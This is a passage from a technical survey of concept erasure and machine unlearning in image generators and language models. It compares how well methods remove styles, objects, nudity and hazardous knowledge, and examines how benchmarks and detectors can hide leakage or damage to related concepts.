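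An image can be recognisable as a tiger and still be of poor quality. After the methods erased "cat", a model trained on human ratings scored the images for freedom from distortion at 72 to 75, down from 88. Amara and colleagues also asked 11 people at their own institution to compare images from the original model with images from an edited model, using concepts that should have survived. The participants preferred the originals for overall quality and for having fewer distortions. When they judged which image matched its label better, the comparison with UCE was closer to a tie. The group was small, but its judgments agree with the automatic scores.

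### Van Gogh without his name

Painters had the worst results in EraseBench, partly because of what the model is asked to erase. The "paraphrase" of a painter describes the style without giving the name. For Van Gogh, it mentions Post-Impressionism, swirling brushstrokes and vibrant, unblended colours. The edited model should no longer produce his style from that description, but it should still reproduce the styles of Paul Cézanne and Émile Bernard, who were also Post-Impressionists. A method that suppresses everything matching the description will also damage Bernard's style, which can be spared only by leaving some of Van Gogh's.

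In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) studied prompts that suggest a target without naming it. After they erased Van Gogh's style with SPM, the prompt "A painting of starry night" still produced images in his style. The prompt is nearly the title of his best-known painting, but it could also describe any night with stars. SPM failed to remove the style on either reading, because a user who meant the painting was indirectly asking for a Van Gogh, and a picture of any other starry night didn't need his style.

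Other prompts are less clear. Fuchi and Takagi give the example of a lone oak under a swirling starry night in vibrant orange and yellow. A user who writes this wants swirls and strong colours, and a model that follows the prompt will produce something like a Van Gogh. To prevent that, the unlearning method would have to ignore part of the request. Whoever wants the style removed needs to specify whether the target is the painter's name, his pictures or swirling paint in general.

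To measure such recoveries, Fuchi and Takagi had a language model write indirect prompts and kept those that produced the target in the original model. They tested 11 methods on 18 concepts. A result scored zero if the target reappeared; otherwise, its score depended on how closely the new image resembled the original. Excluding SDD, which had ruined the model's other images, the methods scored between 0.18 and 0.42 for styles, 0.28 and 0.66 for objects, and 0.52 and 0.75 for celebrities. When the prompt named the painter, the same ten methods scored at least 0.93 on a related measure.

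The low scores for styles have two possible causes. A style covers the whole image, so removing it makes the new image less like the original and lowers the score even when the erasure succeeds. But resemblance scores of this type are seldom near zero for two pictures of the same scene, so averages around 0.2 probably mean that the style often came back. Fuchi and Takagi selected prompts that had worked before, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users would see an erased style return.

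They also found that cats, dogs and frogs were harder to erase than tench, gas pumps and golf balls, which researchers often use as test objects. This is consistent with broader concepts being harder to erase, since dogs have many more varieties and names than golf balls do.

In their Paris example, they asked Stable Diffusion 1.4, with nothing erased, for a musician playing the guitar in front of a landmark of Paris, and it drew both the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe. Suppose a developer had erased the tower. The model could still follow the prompt by drawing only the arch, which would presumably satisfy the user. If it drew the tower anyway, this would be leakage for a client who never wants the tower shown, but not for one who only wants the model to refuse requests for it by name. A prompt for the Paris skyline is harder, because an accurate picture has to include the tower.

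### What to draw instead

People who ask for a concept to be removed seldom say what the model should draw instead. Many methods make the model respond to the concept's name more as it would to an empty prompt. Fuchi and Takagi argue that after Elon Musk is removed, a request for a photo of him should ideally produce a photo of someone else, and their score rewards this.

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* measures how much the choice of target matters, using 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. Erasing "English springer" towards an empty prompt removed the breed completely and badly damaged the other four breeds in the group. It hardly changed the other 20 concepts, except the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells). The original model already drew those two poorly, and they got worse whichever concept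 the researchers erased.

The researchers then tried seven replacements for one target in each group:

- A synonym did the least damage to other concepts, but it also removed the least of the target.
- A closely related kind, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer", gave the best preservation among the replacements that worked.
- The general category, such as "dog", still damaged related breeds and erased slightly less.
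- Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt.

AGE, a method built on these findings, automatically searches for a suitable replacement. When it erased five kinds of object at once, a classifier had the right label among its top five guesses for 95.6 percent of the images of five other kinds, compared with 97.6 percent before erasure. With UCE, the figure was 49.5 percent. AGE kept the erased objects out of the top five guesses in 95.7 percent of images.

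These results depend on which substitutes AGE can choose from. With a list of similar objects written by ChatGPT, it replaced "church" with "chapel" and "shrine", and across all the erased objects, the target was missing from only 42 percent of images. With ImageNet's list of categories, the figure was 93 percent. A chapel might be an acceptable substitute for someone who objects to a particular building, but not for someone who wants no religious buildings.

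In EraseBench, Amara and colleagues used an empty replacement for every method that needs one, so replacing the erased concept with a related kind might have avoided some of the damage they found. They also tried replacing Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism" and the celebrity pet Grumpy Cat with "Internet meme", but this didn't consistently improve the results. Both replacements are general categories, which also did poorly for dogs.

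They also tested a list of neighbouring concepts to preserve, a protection that Wang and colleagues left out. When they erased "cat" and added animals such as tigers and panthers to the retain set one by one, the images of these animals improved, though not to their original quality. But cats gradually came back as well. This would be expected if there were a structural limit on clean erasure. The evidence is example pictures rather than counts, so it is suggestive at best.

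### Tench and cassette players

*HOSE* (Hierarchical Orthogonal Subspace Erasure) is designed to protect everything else by restricting which directions an edit may use. "Hierarchical" refers to the order of the image network's layers, not to a tree of categories, so nothing in the method specifies that a taxi is a car.

HOSE first collects the vectors of many ordinary captions and finds the directions in which they vary most. It reserves these directions for general knowledge and lets the edit respond only to what remains. Let P be the projection onto the remaining directions, W the original weights, and d the difference between the target's vector and its replacement's. For a single target, the change to the weights is

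$$\Delta W=-\,W d\,\frac{(Pd)^{\top}}{\lVert Pd\rVert^{2}}$$

This update maps d to −Wd, so the edited layer gives the same output for the target and its replacement. It maps any vector that lies wholly in the reserved directions to zero. The method reserves fewer directions in deeper layers, which represent more of an object's identity.

The formula can move bystanders a long way when little of the target lies outside the reserved directions. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, the first of two directions is reserved, and the target d is (0.8, 0.6). A bystander with a component of 0.1 in the second direction then moves by about 0.17. If d is (0.995, 0.1), so that the target is almost entirely shared, the same bystander moves by 1, six times as far.

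When erasing Van Gogh's style, HOSE reduced the match between images and prompts less than several rivals did. The average score for his style fell from 27.9 to 26.4, compared with 25.8 after ESD and 25.1 after SDD. The score for other styles fell from 27.6 to 27.2, compared with 25.9 after ESD and 23.4 after SDD. Nobody knows what the score for his style would be after perfect erasure, since a picture of sunflowers in another style still matches much of a prompt for Van Gogh's sunflowers.

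In the object tests, erasing "parachute" lowered the detection rate for parachutes by 97 points, and erasing "English springer" lowered the rate for that breed by 83. Erasing "tench" lowered the rate for tench by only 64 points, and detection of churches and cassette players also fell by 11 points each. The paper's explanation includes shared watery backgrounds, but these are unlikely to link a tench to a church or a cassette player. The 11-point drops may also be due to chance. Nearly all the figures are multiples of 2.78 percent, or one in 36, which suggests that there were 36 images per object and that each of these drops represents only four images.

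Detection of "cassette player" fell by 56 percentage points. Overlap with other electronic devices may explain why the drop wasn't larger, but the results don't include the detection rate before unlearning. If the detector had recognised cassette players in 60 percent of the original images, a drop of 56 points would be almost complete removal.

The target "cassette player" may itself be poorly defined. In the classifier tests for *Fantastic Targets*, before any erasure, it was the top guess for only 5.4 percent of the images that Stable Diffusion drew from that name, although it was among the top five for 96.6 percent. The classifier evidently had trouble telling these pictures from tape decks, radios and other equipment. Researchers have to decide whether a radio with a tape deck is a cassette player before they can count the images that remain after erasure as failures.

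## Nudity, violence and words with two meanings: targets without agreed borders

Many people care where nudity begins, and they disagree, whereas few people outside a laboratory care whether a radio with a tape deck counts as a cassette player. Researchers who erase nudity from a model still have to report a number, so they adopt a working definition made up of words to erase, prompts to test and a detector to count what remains.

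### Counting body parts

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD on this target by erasing a single word, "nudity". They then generated 4,703 images from I2P, a collection of prompts for inappropriate pictures that was released with the SLD method. They counted nudity with NudeNet, an open-source detector that marks body parts in a picture and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1. They included nine of its 16 classes, all for exposed parts.

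Papers on newer methods report large reductions on I2P. *ScaleErasure* (2026) applies its method to an image generator that builds pictures at successively larger scales. NudeNet detected 1,042 exposed body parts before erasure and 182 afterwards, a fall of 83 percent. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) steers selected regions of the picture while Stable Diffusion runs. With this method, EBSG, 59 of 60 sexual prompts from I2P produced an acceptable image, compared with 41 for the unmodified model. Both counts include images graded as partial violations.

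The first of these results depends heavily on which body parts count as nudity. Of the 1,042 detections, 485 were armpits, 195 were bellies and 31 were feet. The second column below leaves out those three classes.

| Method | All nine classes | Without armpits, bellies and feet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,042 | 331 |
| ScaleErasure | 182 (−83%) | 47 (−86%) |
| ESD | 296 (−72%) | 91 (−73%) |
| SLD, strong setting | 474 (−55%) | 167 (−50%) |
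| RECE | 549 (−47%) | 294 (−11%) |
| UCE | 646 (−38%) | 358 (+8%) |

ScaleErasure and ESD each do equally well on both lists. UCE seems to remove more than a third of the nudity on the long list but none on the short one, because most of its reduction was in armpits, while the count of exposed female breasts rose from 283 to 303.

*Beyond Text Prompts* uses the full list of nine classes with a confidence threshold of 0.6, while *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) uses the shorter list of six with a threshold of 0.45. *SHIFT* (2026) counts detections instead of images, so a man in swimming trunks can add several detections to the total, while a nude woman seen from behind may add only one.

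The choice of threshold can be just as arbitrary. *GEM* (2026) counts a picture as unsafe at a detection confidence of 0.6 but, to spare its readers, puts black boxes over its own illustrations at 0.2, so a body part detected at 0.4 is censored in the illustrations but counted as safe in the results. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses two versions of NudeNet, two thresholds and two lists of body parts, in each case to match the rules of an earlier paper. This keeps the comparison within each table fair, but percentages from different tables can't be compared.

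NudeNet also misses many nude pictures. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested it on real and generated pictures and found that it detected only 50 to 57 percent of the nude ones, although about 99 percent of the pictures it flagged were nude. These misses skew a percentage reduction only if their rate differs before and after erasure, and it may differ because erasure can distort bodies. Kil and colleagues show images that had collapsed into noise and that NudeNet passed as safe, so a method can score well by ruining the picture.

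### Swimwear, paintings and medical images

The detector also flags harmless pictures. Kil and colleagues found that NudeNet flags swimwear and sports clothes, and raised the threshold to 0.8 to reduce false alarms. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (*VisualErase*, 2026) found that it often flags censored or non-explicit pictures, so they instead used a vision-language model (one that takes both pictures and text) to decide whether a picture contains recognisable explicit nudity. These findings are compatible with the 99 percent from Liu's team if few of that team's harmless pictures were borderline. If a detector flags swimwear, an unlearning method can improve its score by removing beach scenes.

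Someone also has to decide what the model should draw instead. Xiang and colleagues trained their model on 109 pairs of pictures, each a nude and a copy with opaque clothing painted on. Adding clothing is sensible for a photograph of a person on a beach, but it would defeat the purpose of a painting of Venus or a drawing that teaches medical students where the muscles are.

The usual test of retention wouldn't reveal such losses. Researchers generate images from thousands of captions of everyday scenes in the MS-COCO collection, then measure the images' overall quality and their match to the captions. A model could lose the ability to make anatomical drawings with hardly any change in either score. Published figures for nude paintings, medical images or swimwear after erasure are hard to find, so it is unclear how much of this material current methods destroy. Researchers could measure this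 with little effort by writing ordinary prompts for each kind of picture and asking a varied group of people which ones a model should still draw after nudity is erased. They could then report the losses for each kind, along with how far the group disagreed.

In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) erased nudity, violence and disturbing content together from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then prompted it for photographs of the 100 dictionary words closest to the target according to CLIP, a model that compares text with images. For "baby", all ten of the original model's images showed a baby, compared with none after erasure with ESD and one after MACE. For "machine", the count fell from eight of ten to zero with both methods. Because machines aren't people, much of the damage must come from something other than confusion between nudity and people.

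### What violence looks like

A nude picture contains a body that a detector can find, but a violent picture may show blood, a fist, a gun or a burning house. A gun may also appear in a nonviolent picture, such as one in a museum catalogue. Kil and colleagues deal with this by dividing each target into groups of examples, which for violence include blood, brutal actions and weapons. They pair each group with its own harmless replacement, such as "clothed person" for "naked body".

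Dividing the target into groups made no difference for sexual content. When Kil and colleagues merged the groups into a single average, the share of acceptable images stayed at 98.3 percent for sexual content but fell from 58.3 to 46.7 percent for self-harm and from 46.7 to 36.7 percent for illegal acts. Removing the example pictures and keeping only the words also left the share unchanged for sexual content, but lowered it from 88.3 to 71.7 percent for violence. One explanation is that nudity looks much the same from one picture to the next, whereas the other targets need several descriptions. But the result for sexual content was already so close to 100 percent that a better method could hardly improve it.

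The next table gives the percentage of images that a vision-language model judged acceptable for 60 I2P prompts in each category. An acceptable image had to avoid a full violation and still be relevant to the subject. The last column shows how often the model's judgments matched the majority view of a group of people on about 40 images per category, counting "safe" and "partial violation" as the same answer.

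| Category | Unmodified model | EBSG | Judge agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 68.3 | 98.3 | 93.0 |
| Violence | 36.7 | 88.3 | 90.0 |
| Shocking content | 15.0 | 93.3 | 76.2 |
| Hate | 25.0 | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| Harassment | 25.0 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Self-harm | 43.3 | 58.3 | 82.1 |
| Illegal acts | 31.7 | 46.7 | 88.4 |

The judge model agreed with the human majority least often on harassment. When "safe" and "partial violation" counted as different answers, agreement fell to 45 percent for harassment, compared with 84 percent for sexual content. This suggests that harassment has a vaguer border, though agreement among the people themselves would be better evidence. The judge was also strict, labeling 85 images across all categories as full violations when the majority agreed on only 32, so the methods may do better than their scores imply.

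Most other work grades violence with Q16, a classifier built on CLIP that labels a picture as inappropriate or not. On the self-harm prompts, SLD's strongest setting ranked best of all methods under Q16, which flagged only 13 percent of its images, and worst under Kil's judge, which passed only 5 percent of them. The rankings differ partly because an image unrelated to self-harm passes Q16 but fails the judge's relevance rule. It is hard to say which grader is right, because self-harm has no obvious harmless version the way a nude has a clothed one.

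Some definitions mix the two targets. *SHIFT* counts an I2P image as inappropriate if Q16 flags it or if NudeNet detects any of the nine exposed body parts. Under this rule, a violent scene with a barefoot man still counts as inappropriate after all the violence is removed.

### Broad comparisons by type of concept

Moon and colleagues compared seven methods on 33 concepts, with about 10,000 prompts for each. Two of the methods, AC and SA, have not appeared earlier in this report. AC trains the model to draw a more ordinary alternative, and SA adapts techniques for teaching a model new tasks without losing old ones. The table shows the percentage of images in which a detector still found the target. The last column instead gives the percentage of images that correctly depicted the 100 nearby words, such as "baby", after the methods erased nudity, violence and disturbing content.

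| Method | Celebrities | Cartoon and game characters | Painters' styles | Nudity | Violence | Disturbing content | Nearby words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 51.5 | 71.8 | 70.9 | 60.9 |
| Receler | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 16.3 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| ESD | 8.5 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 22.2 | 36.8 | 44.0 | 12.4 |
| SLD | 1.2 | 34.9 | 21.3 | 22.5 | 38.3 | 40.8 | 54.1 |
| SA | 0.2 | 16.3 | 19.9 | 29.8 | 35.9 | 32.6 | 9.7 |
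| MACE | 0.2 | 5.0 | 19.6 | 39.9 | 39.1 | 24.3 | 13.3 |
| AC | 2.2 | 33.0 | 41.3 | 27.5 | 50.0 | 53.9 | 45.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 3.4 | 36.3 | 51.4 | 68.2 | 61.4 | 57.1 |

Every method came close to removing celebrities, but none did so for violence. Moon and colleagues suggest that the wide range of words associated with such content makes it harder to remove. The comparison isn't quite like for like, though, because each celebrity was removed from a separate model, while nudity, violence and disturbing content had to be removed from a single model at once. The celebrity results also came from a face detector that looks for one particular person, while the other three targets were graded by Q16, which flags anything inappropriate. The nudity column is the least trustworthy, because Q16 recognised fewer than 6 percent of generated nude pictures in the test by Liu and colleagues.

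The last column shows that much of ESD's damage was avoidable, though some may well be inevitable when the target is vague. SLD and ESD removed nearly the same amount of nudity, violence and disturbing content, but SLD scored 54.1 percent on the nearby words, close to the original 60.9, while ESD scored 12.4.

In *Six-CD*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared ten methods and included objects, which Moon and colleagues had left out as too general. They too found harm and nudity harder to remove than celebrities, characters, objects and styles. ESD and MACE did well on everything except harm, where a detector still flagged around 55 percent of images. The researchers attribute this to the limited list of words each method receives, which can't cover the almost unlimited vocabulary of harm.

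They also report the share of nude or harmful images left after erasure. (The caption labels these figures as the share removed, but the discussion makes sense only if they are the share that remained.) ESD left 18 percent of the nude images and 64 percent of the harmful ones, and UCE left 15 and 78 percent. Eight of the nine methods with figures left a larger share of the harmful images than of the nude ones. Part of this gap may come from how the two categories were defined. For prompts without finer labels, Ren and colleagues counted whatever NudeNet detected as nudity and whatever Q16 flagged among the rest as harm. Harm is then a leftover category, whose images have even less in common. They also used the same two detectors to grade the results.

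UCE's 15 percent contradicts the other tests. UCE removed almost no nudity in Moon's benchmark, and in Kil's test on sexual prompts the share of acceptable images fell from 68.3 to 60 percent. The prompts, the detectors and possibly the lists of words to erase differed between these tests, so a single figure for how well UCE removes nudity means very little until someone varies them one at a time.

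I2P is a weak test, and both benchmarks try to improve on it. Ren and colleagues combined it with three other collections of prompts and kept the prompts that most often produced the target, while Moon and colleagues had a language model write new ones. Moon's team also cites a finding that only 2.8 percent of images from I2P prompts had a NudeNet probability above 50 percent. That is partly because only one of the seven kinds of content in I2P is sexual, but Ren and colleagues found that even most of the nudity prompts seldom produce nudity. A method can't show much improvement on a prompt that was already harmless. Still, the weak prompts hardly affect the ranking of methods, since results on all the nudity prompts correlated at 0.98 with results on only the most effective ones.

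### Cranes, princes and other words with two senses

With a word like "crane", the difficulty is that two easily distinguished targets share a name. *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) studied image generators that sometimes draw both senses of such a word in one picture. It proposes that the model represents the word as a sum of contributions from each sense. In support of this, editing the representation towards one sense made that sense appear much more often, even when the model had rarely drawn it before.

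If this is right, erasing one sense should be possible, but erasing the word would be a mistake. Let the bird be the vector (1, 0), the machine (0, 1) and the word "crane" their sum, (1, 1). The smallest edits that send either the word or only the bird to zero are

$$W_{\text{word}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad W_{\text{bird}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first edit turns the bird into (0.5, −0.5) and the machine into (−0.5, 0.5). Half of the bird remains available to prompts that describe it without the name, and the machine is damaged even though it was not a target for removal. The second edit turns "crane" into (0, 1), so the word now produces only the machine. Real text encoders also adjust a word's vector to its context, so a prompt like "a crane lifting steel beams" would probably be better protected than the word "crane" alone.

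Nobody seems to have published an experiment that erases one sense of a word and measures the effect on the other. The closest result comes by accident from Moon's benchmark, which included "prince" among the words near Taylor Swift, presumably because it is also the name of a singer. The original model drew a prince in all ten images. After Taylor Swift was erased, UCE's model did so in seven, ESD's in five and MACE's in one. The scores don't show whether the missing princes were singers, which would be damage to a similar concept, or kings' sons, which would be damage to the word's other sense.

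A proper test could use "crane", "apple" and "bat". Researchers would erase one sense of each word, once by giving the method only the word and once by adding a description such as "the bird" and putting the other sense on the keep list. They would then count how often both senses appear in images from three sorts of ordinary prompt: the bare word, the word in a scene that makes its meaning clear, and a description that avoids the word. Herons and bulldozers would serve as controls for "crane". If erasing the bird also removed construction cranes but not bulldozers, the shared name would be the likely cause. If bulldozers declined too, the method would be damaging pictures of machinery in general. A model that drew only construction cranes for the bare word "crane" would be correct, since a model retrained without pictures of the bird would do the same.

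## Which concepts have been tested and which failures recur

The research has several gaps, including words with two senses, such as "crane". The table compares nine groups of targets that researchers have tested. It lists what makes each one ambiguous or interconnected, where unlearning looked clean, what exposed a failure and the most likely mechanism.

| Target | Ambiguity | Interconnection | Looked clean on | Failure exposed by | Likely mechanism |
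|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | Almost none | Same question format as the retained authors | Questions about one author | Questions about two authors at once | One decision for the whole prompt |
| *Harry Potter*, songs and books | Which documents the request covers | Quotations, stock phrases, a general habit of reciting | Story completions; reciting the requested works | Trivia questions; reciting other works | Training on one text format; a general stop to reciting |
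| Real people and family ties | No data specified for the people | Facts that follow from other facts | Direct questions about the fact | Deduction from remaining facts; questions about neighbours | Supporting facts left in place; refusals that spread |
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Disagreement over what is hazardous | Medicine and network defence use the same knowledge | Multiple choice; average over all subjects | Virology alone; one changed answer; probabilities of the answer texts | Noise set off by vocabulary like that of the forget texts |
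| Biology in Wikipedia models | Some biology unlabelled | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | Retained text, in the most separated models | Equal forgetting in less separated models | Shared internal structure |
| Gender | Secrecy or fairness within an occupation | Correlation with occupation | Linear classifiers | Non-linear classifiers; comparisons within an occupation | The edit makes only the averages equal |
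| Dogs, horses and castles | Whether a mare is a neighbour or a target | Shared appearance and settings | Prompts that name the target | Scenes without the name; pictures of neighbours | An edit tied to the name, or one that is too broad |
| Red cars and Van Gogh | Which kinds and descriptions count | Categories, attributes, related styles | The bare name | Variants such as "red bird"; descriptions of a style | A word's vector changes with its context |
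| Nudity, violence and words with two senses | Disputed borders; several meanings | Bodies in art and medicine; nearby words | Counts of detected body parts | A different list of body parts; pictures of nearby words | Short word lists for a varied target |

Most of the tests that found no failure named the target or used the same format as the training. Ordinary questions and prompts were usually enough to expose the failures. Thaker and colleagues deliberately used only such questions. They assumed the weakest reasonable attacker, who asks coherent English questions on the benchmark's subject and doesn't use software to search for weaknesses.

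### The same few targets

Thaker and colleagues also surveyed the tests used in 72 language-model papers from 2024 in a public list of unlearning research. Of these papers, 82 percent used separate forget and retain questions. Five benchmarks made up nearly half of all evaluations, and TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31 percent of the papers. The other three were the *Harry Potter* test, PKU-SafeRLHF (a collection of safe and unsafe answers), and a set of 20,000 passages that are easy to extract from a model. Papers that used one of the five received more than 80 percent of the citations. The list's maintainers chose what to include, so these shares may not represent the whole field.

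No newer count seems to exist, but the choice of benchmarks has changed little. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that act as agents, describes TOFU, WMDP and MUSE as dominant. MUSE tests whether a model has forgotten news articles or books, and checks for privacy leaks. *UnlearningSoup* and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which propose new methods, use all three. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, TOFU is the only one of the three whose forget set is fully separable from what the model should keep. Researchers therefore do work on interconnected knowledge, but they still treat each WMDP question as entirely hazardous or entirely harmless.

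A comparable count for image generators is also missing. *AEGIS* (2026) names nudity, painters' styles and objects as the three main tasks, and other recent papers make similar choices. *HyperErase* (2026) and *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) both cover nudity, three painters' styles and ten objects. The objects in *AEGIS* come from Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart. In image classification, six of the eight earlier studies that Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) list in *Are We Truly Forgetting?* removed only one class.

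These tests rarely cover some kinds of request. *FAME* (2025) notes that the language-model benchmarks it reviews are all in English, and that TOFU requires a model to forget everything about a person. A novelist might instead want a model to forget an old criminal conviction but remember their novels. Peleg and colleagues' test of 25 facts about the *Challenger* disaster is closer to this kind of selective request. Few tests seem to cover a single sense of a word, borderline cases such as anatomical drawings, or abstract ideas such as a scientific theory or a political doctrine. An abstract idea would be hard to remove because people can explain it without any distinctive name and it has no typical appearance.

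### Six failures and the reports that hide them

The failures in the nine cases fall into six groups. Each group has a test that can detect it and a common way of reporting results that can hide it.

| Failure | Test that detects it | Report that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage through context or inference | Scenes, descriptions and chains of questions that don't name the target | Success rate on prompts that name the target |
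| Damage to neighbours | A separate score for the closest concepts | An average over all subjects or over unrelated objects |
| Filtering on surface cues | Prompts that mix both kinds of content; a forget-set term in a harmless question | Separate forget and retain scores |
| A badly chosen forget set | The same method with several forget sets | One score per method with a fixed forget set |
| Suppression without removal | Other answer formats, internal activations, brief retraining | Accuracy in a single answer format |
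| Misleading measurement | Models known to have or lack the target | A percentage without its threshold or reference model |

Recent papers still report averages that can hide damage to closely related concepts. After erasing one object, *HyperErase* checks the other nine in its set, and *Localized Concept Erasure* checks the other 12 objects and styles in its set. Neither set includes anything closely related to a parachute, for example. *Forget What Comes Next* uses a better retain set for WMDP than Li and colleagues did, replacing general encyclopedia articles with papers on general biology and passages on general computer science. This might preserve virology knowledge, but the paper measures retention by overall MMLU accuracy, which a loss in virology would barely change.

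A model's reliance on surface cues is hardest to notice when the training and test questions are the same. PKU-SafeRLHF provides separate test questions, but Thaker and colleagues found papers that claimed success based on the questions used for training.

One mechanism can cause several of these failures. In some models, for example, words from the forget set trigger noise, which probably causes several of them. Counting failures would then overstate the number of separate problems to solve.

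### Testing the measures

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable 12 measures of forgetting are, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They trained 30 versions of the model on facts about 20 TOFU authors, some presented as biographies or paraphrases, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. A measure's faithfulness score is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random model trained on the facts than to a random one trained without them, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

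They also checked whether a passing score held up under two changes to an unlearned model. One was to store the weights less precisely, which adds no knowledge, so the measure shouldn't suddenly detect more of it. The other was to train the model on the forgotten facts again and compare its gain with that of a retain model, which had never seen them:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{gain of the retain model}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}},\,1\right)$$

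If the retain model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, R is 0.4. The unlearned model probably still had some of the knowledge, even though it had passed the measure. The table gives results for five of the measures. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so one low number lowers it a lot.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Less precise weights | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
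| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (from the loss) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength measures how much of a text a model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. Membership inference uses a model's outputs to estimate whether a text was in its training data. The truth ratio, on which TOFU's forget quality is based, was the best of the 12 metrics at detecting knowledge, but many models that passed it relearned the facts faster than the retain model.

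These scores come from tests on invented authors, so a measure that works here may do worse on a concept whose boundaries are disputed. The scores also cover only the target, so a measure could score perfectly without detecting any damage to related concepts.

Dorna and colleagues then ranked eight unlearning methods by a harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and usefulness. SimNPO came first with 0.53, RMU scored 0.52 and NPO scored 0.15. The retain model, which is the ideal on TOFU, scored only 0.58 because its forgetting score was 0.31. A model that scored 0.5 on forgetting and otherwise matched the retain model would get about 0.75, even though it is further from the ideal. In practice, most such models lose points on privacy. Gradient ascent with a retain term scored 0.97 on forgetting but 0.003 on privacy. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of combining the scores can produce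 very different rankings.

Other comparisons have simpler flaws. Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and count any failure to reproduce the answers as forgetting. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* counts a painter's style as present if it is among a classifier's top ten predictions, but counts an object such as a parachute or a church only if it is the top prediction. This will make styles look harder to erase than objects even if both are equally faint in the pictures.

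### What remains inside a classifier

Even a reliable test of a model's answers can fail to detect what the model retains internally. Kim and colleagues removed 100 random classes from ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and compared the results with a network retrained without those classes. One of the best methods was pseudo-labelling, which trains the network to give each forgotten image the most likely label among the remaining classes. It took 30 minutes, whereas retraining took about 78 hours. On new photographs, accuracy on the forgotten classes fell from 76.1 to 1.0 percent, while accuracy on the remaining classes was 76.9 percent, compared with 75.6 percent for the retrained network.

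Kim and colleagues then compared the networks' features, the numbers that each one computes before choosing a label. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two networks treat the same pictures as similar and reaches 1 for a perfect match. They also trained a simple classifier on each network's features, using three other collections of pictures, and measured the difference in accuracy, G. The combined score is

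$$\text{AGR}=(1-G)\times\text{CKA}$$

The retrained network scores 1 because it is compared with itself. Pseudo-labelling scored 0.84, and DUCK, the best method on this measure, scored 0.85. The original network, with nothing removed, would score about 0.81 by the same formula. The methods had therefore changed the labels much more than the features. Kim and colleagues found that changing only the last layer gave similar results, and suggest that the methods work this way because it is enough to pass an accuracy test.

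All the unlearned networks had features more similar to the original network's than to the retrained one's. This is weaker evidence of incomplete unlearning than it seems, because an unlearned network starts from the original's weights while the retrained one starts from random weights. Even two networks retrained from different random weights would score below 1 for similarity to each other. If they scored 0.95, the best unlearning methods would have left much of what they were meant to remove, but if they scored 0.85, DUCK's features would be as close to the ideal as another retrained network's. Retraining a second network would take a lot of compute, but it would make the scores much easier to interpret.

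Choosing classes at random also makes the test easier. A network retrained without them still had features about 88 percent similar to the original's, presumably because the remaining classes require nearly the same features. For example, a network that never sees one species of bird still learns about beaks and feathers from the others. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the 100 to 300 classes most similar to those in one of the other collections. As they removed more classes, the two best methods still scored well on accuracy but worse on features.

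When an interconnected target's neighbours remain in the training data, even a model retrained without the target will have many of the features that represent it, so finding them in an unlearned model doesn't prove that unlearning has failed. However, Kim and colleagues studied only classifiers, and image generators and language models may behave differently.

### Weak methods, weak tests or hard concepts

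Experiments that compare two methods on the same target with the same test suggest that weak methods explain part of the gap. At similar levels of removal, SLD did far less damage than ESD, and RECE did less than STEREO, so much of the damage in these experiments was avoidable. But even the better methods lost some neighbouring concepts or left some of the target, so weak methods may not explain the whole gap.

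Some failures came as a surprise because the tests were weak. Better tests of the *Harry Potter* model, for example, would have revealed the problem earlier but not solved it. Some tests also make methods look worse than they are, for instance by counting subtypes of the target concept as related concepts that the model should keep.

The argument that the concepts themselves limit unlearning is strongest where it doesn't depend on any particular method, as with the correlation between gender and occupation, lines that a song shares with a poem, and family ties that can be inferred from other facts.

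Wang and colleagues make a similar claim about horses and donkeys. They regard leakage and damage to neighbouring concepts as results of the same overlap in a model's representation, and note that methods designed to protect neighbours improved the trade-off between the two but didn't eliminate it. Their proof doesn't establish that the damage is unavoidable. Overlap also depends on how a model was trained, as the Wikipedia models showed, so a limit found in one model may not apply to the same concept in another.

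Ambiguity is a separate limit, because better methods and tests can't determine what a request covers. These experiments differ in their targets, models and measures, so their results can't be combined to estimate how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

### Two critiques and the developers' answer

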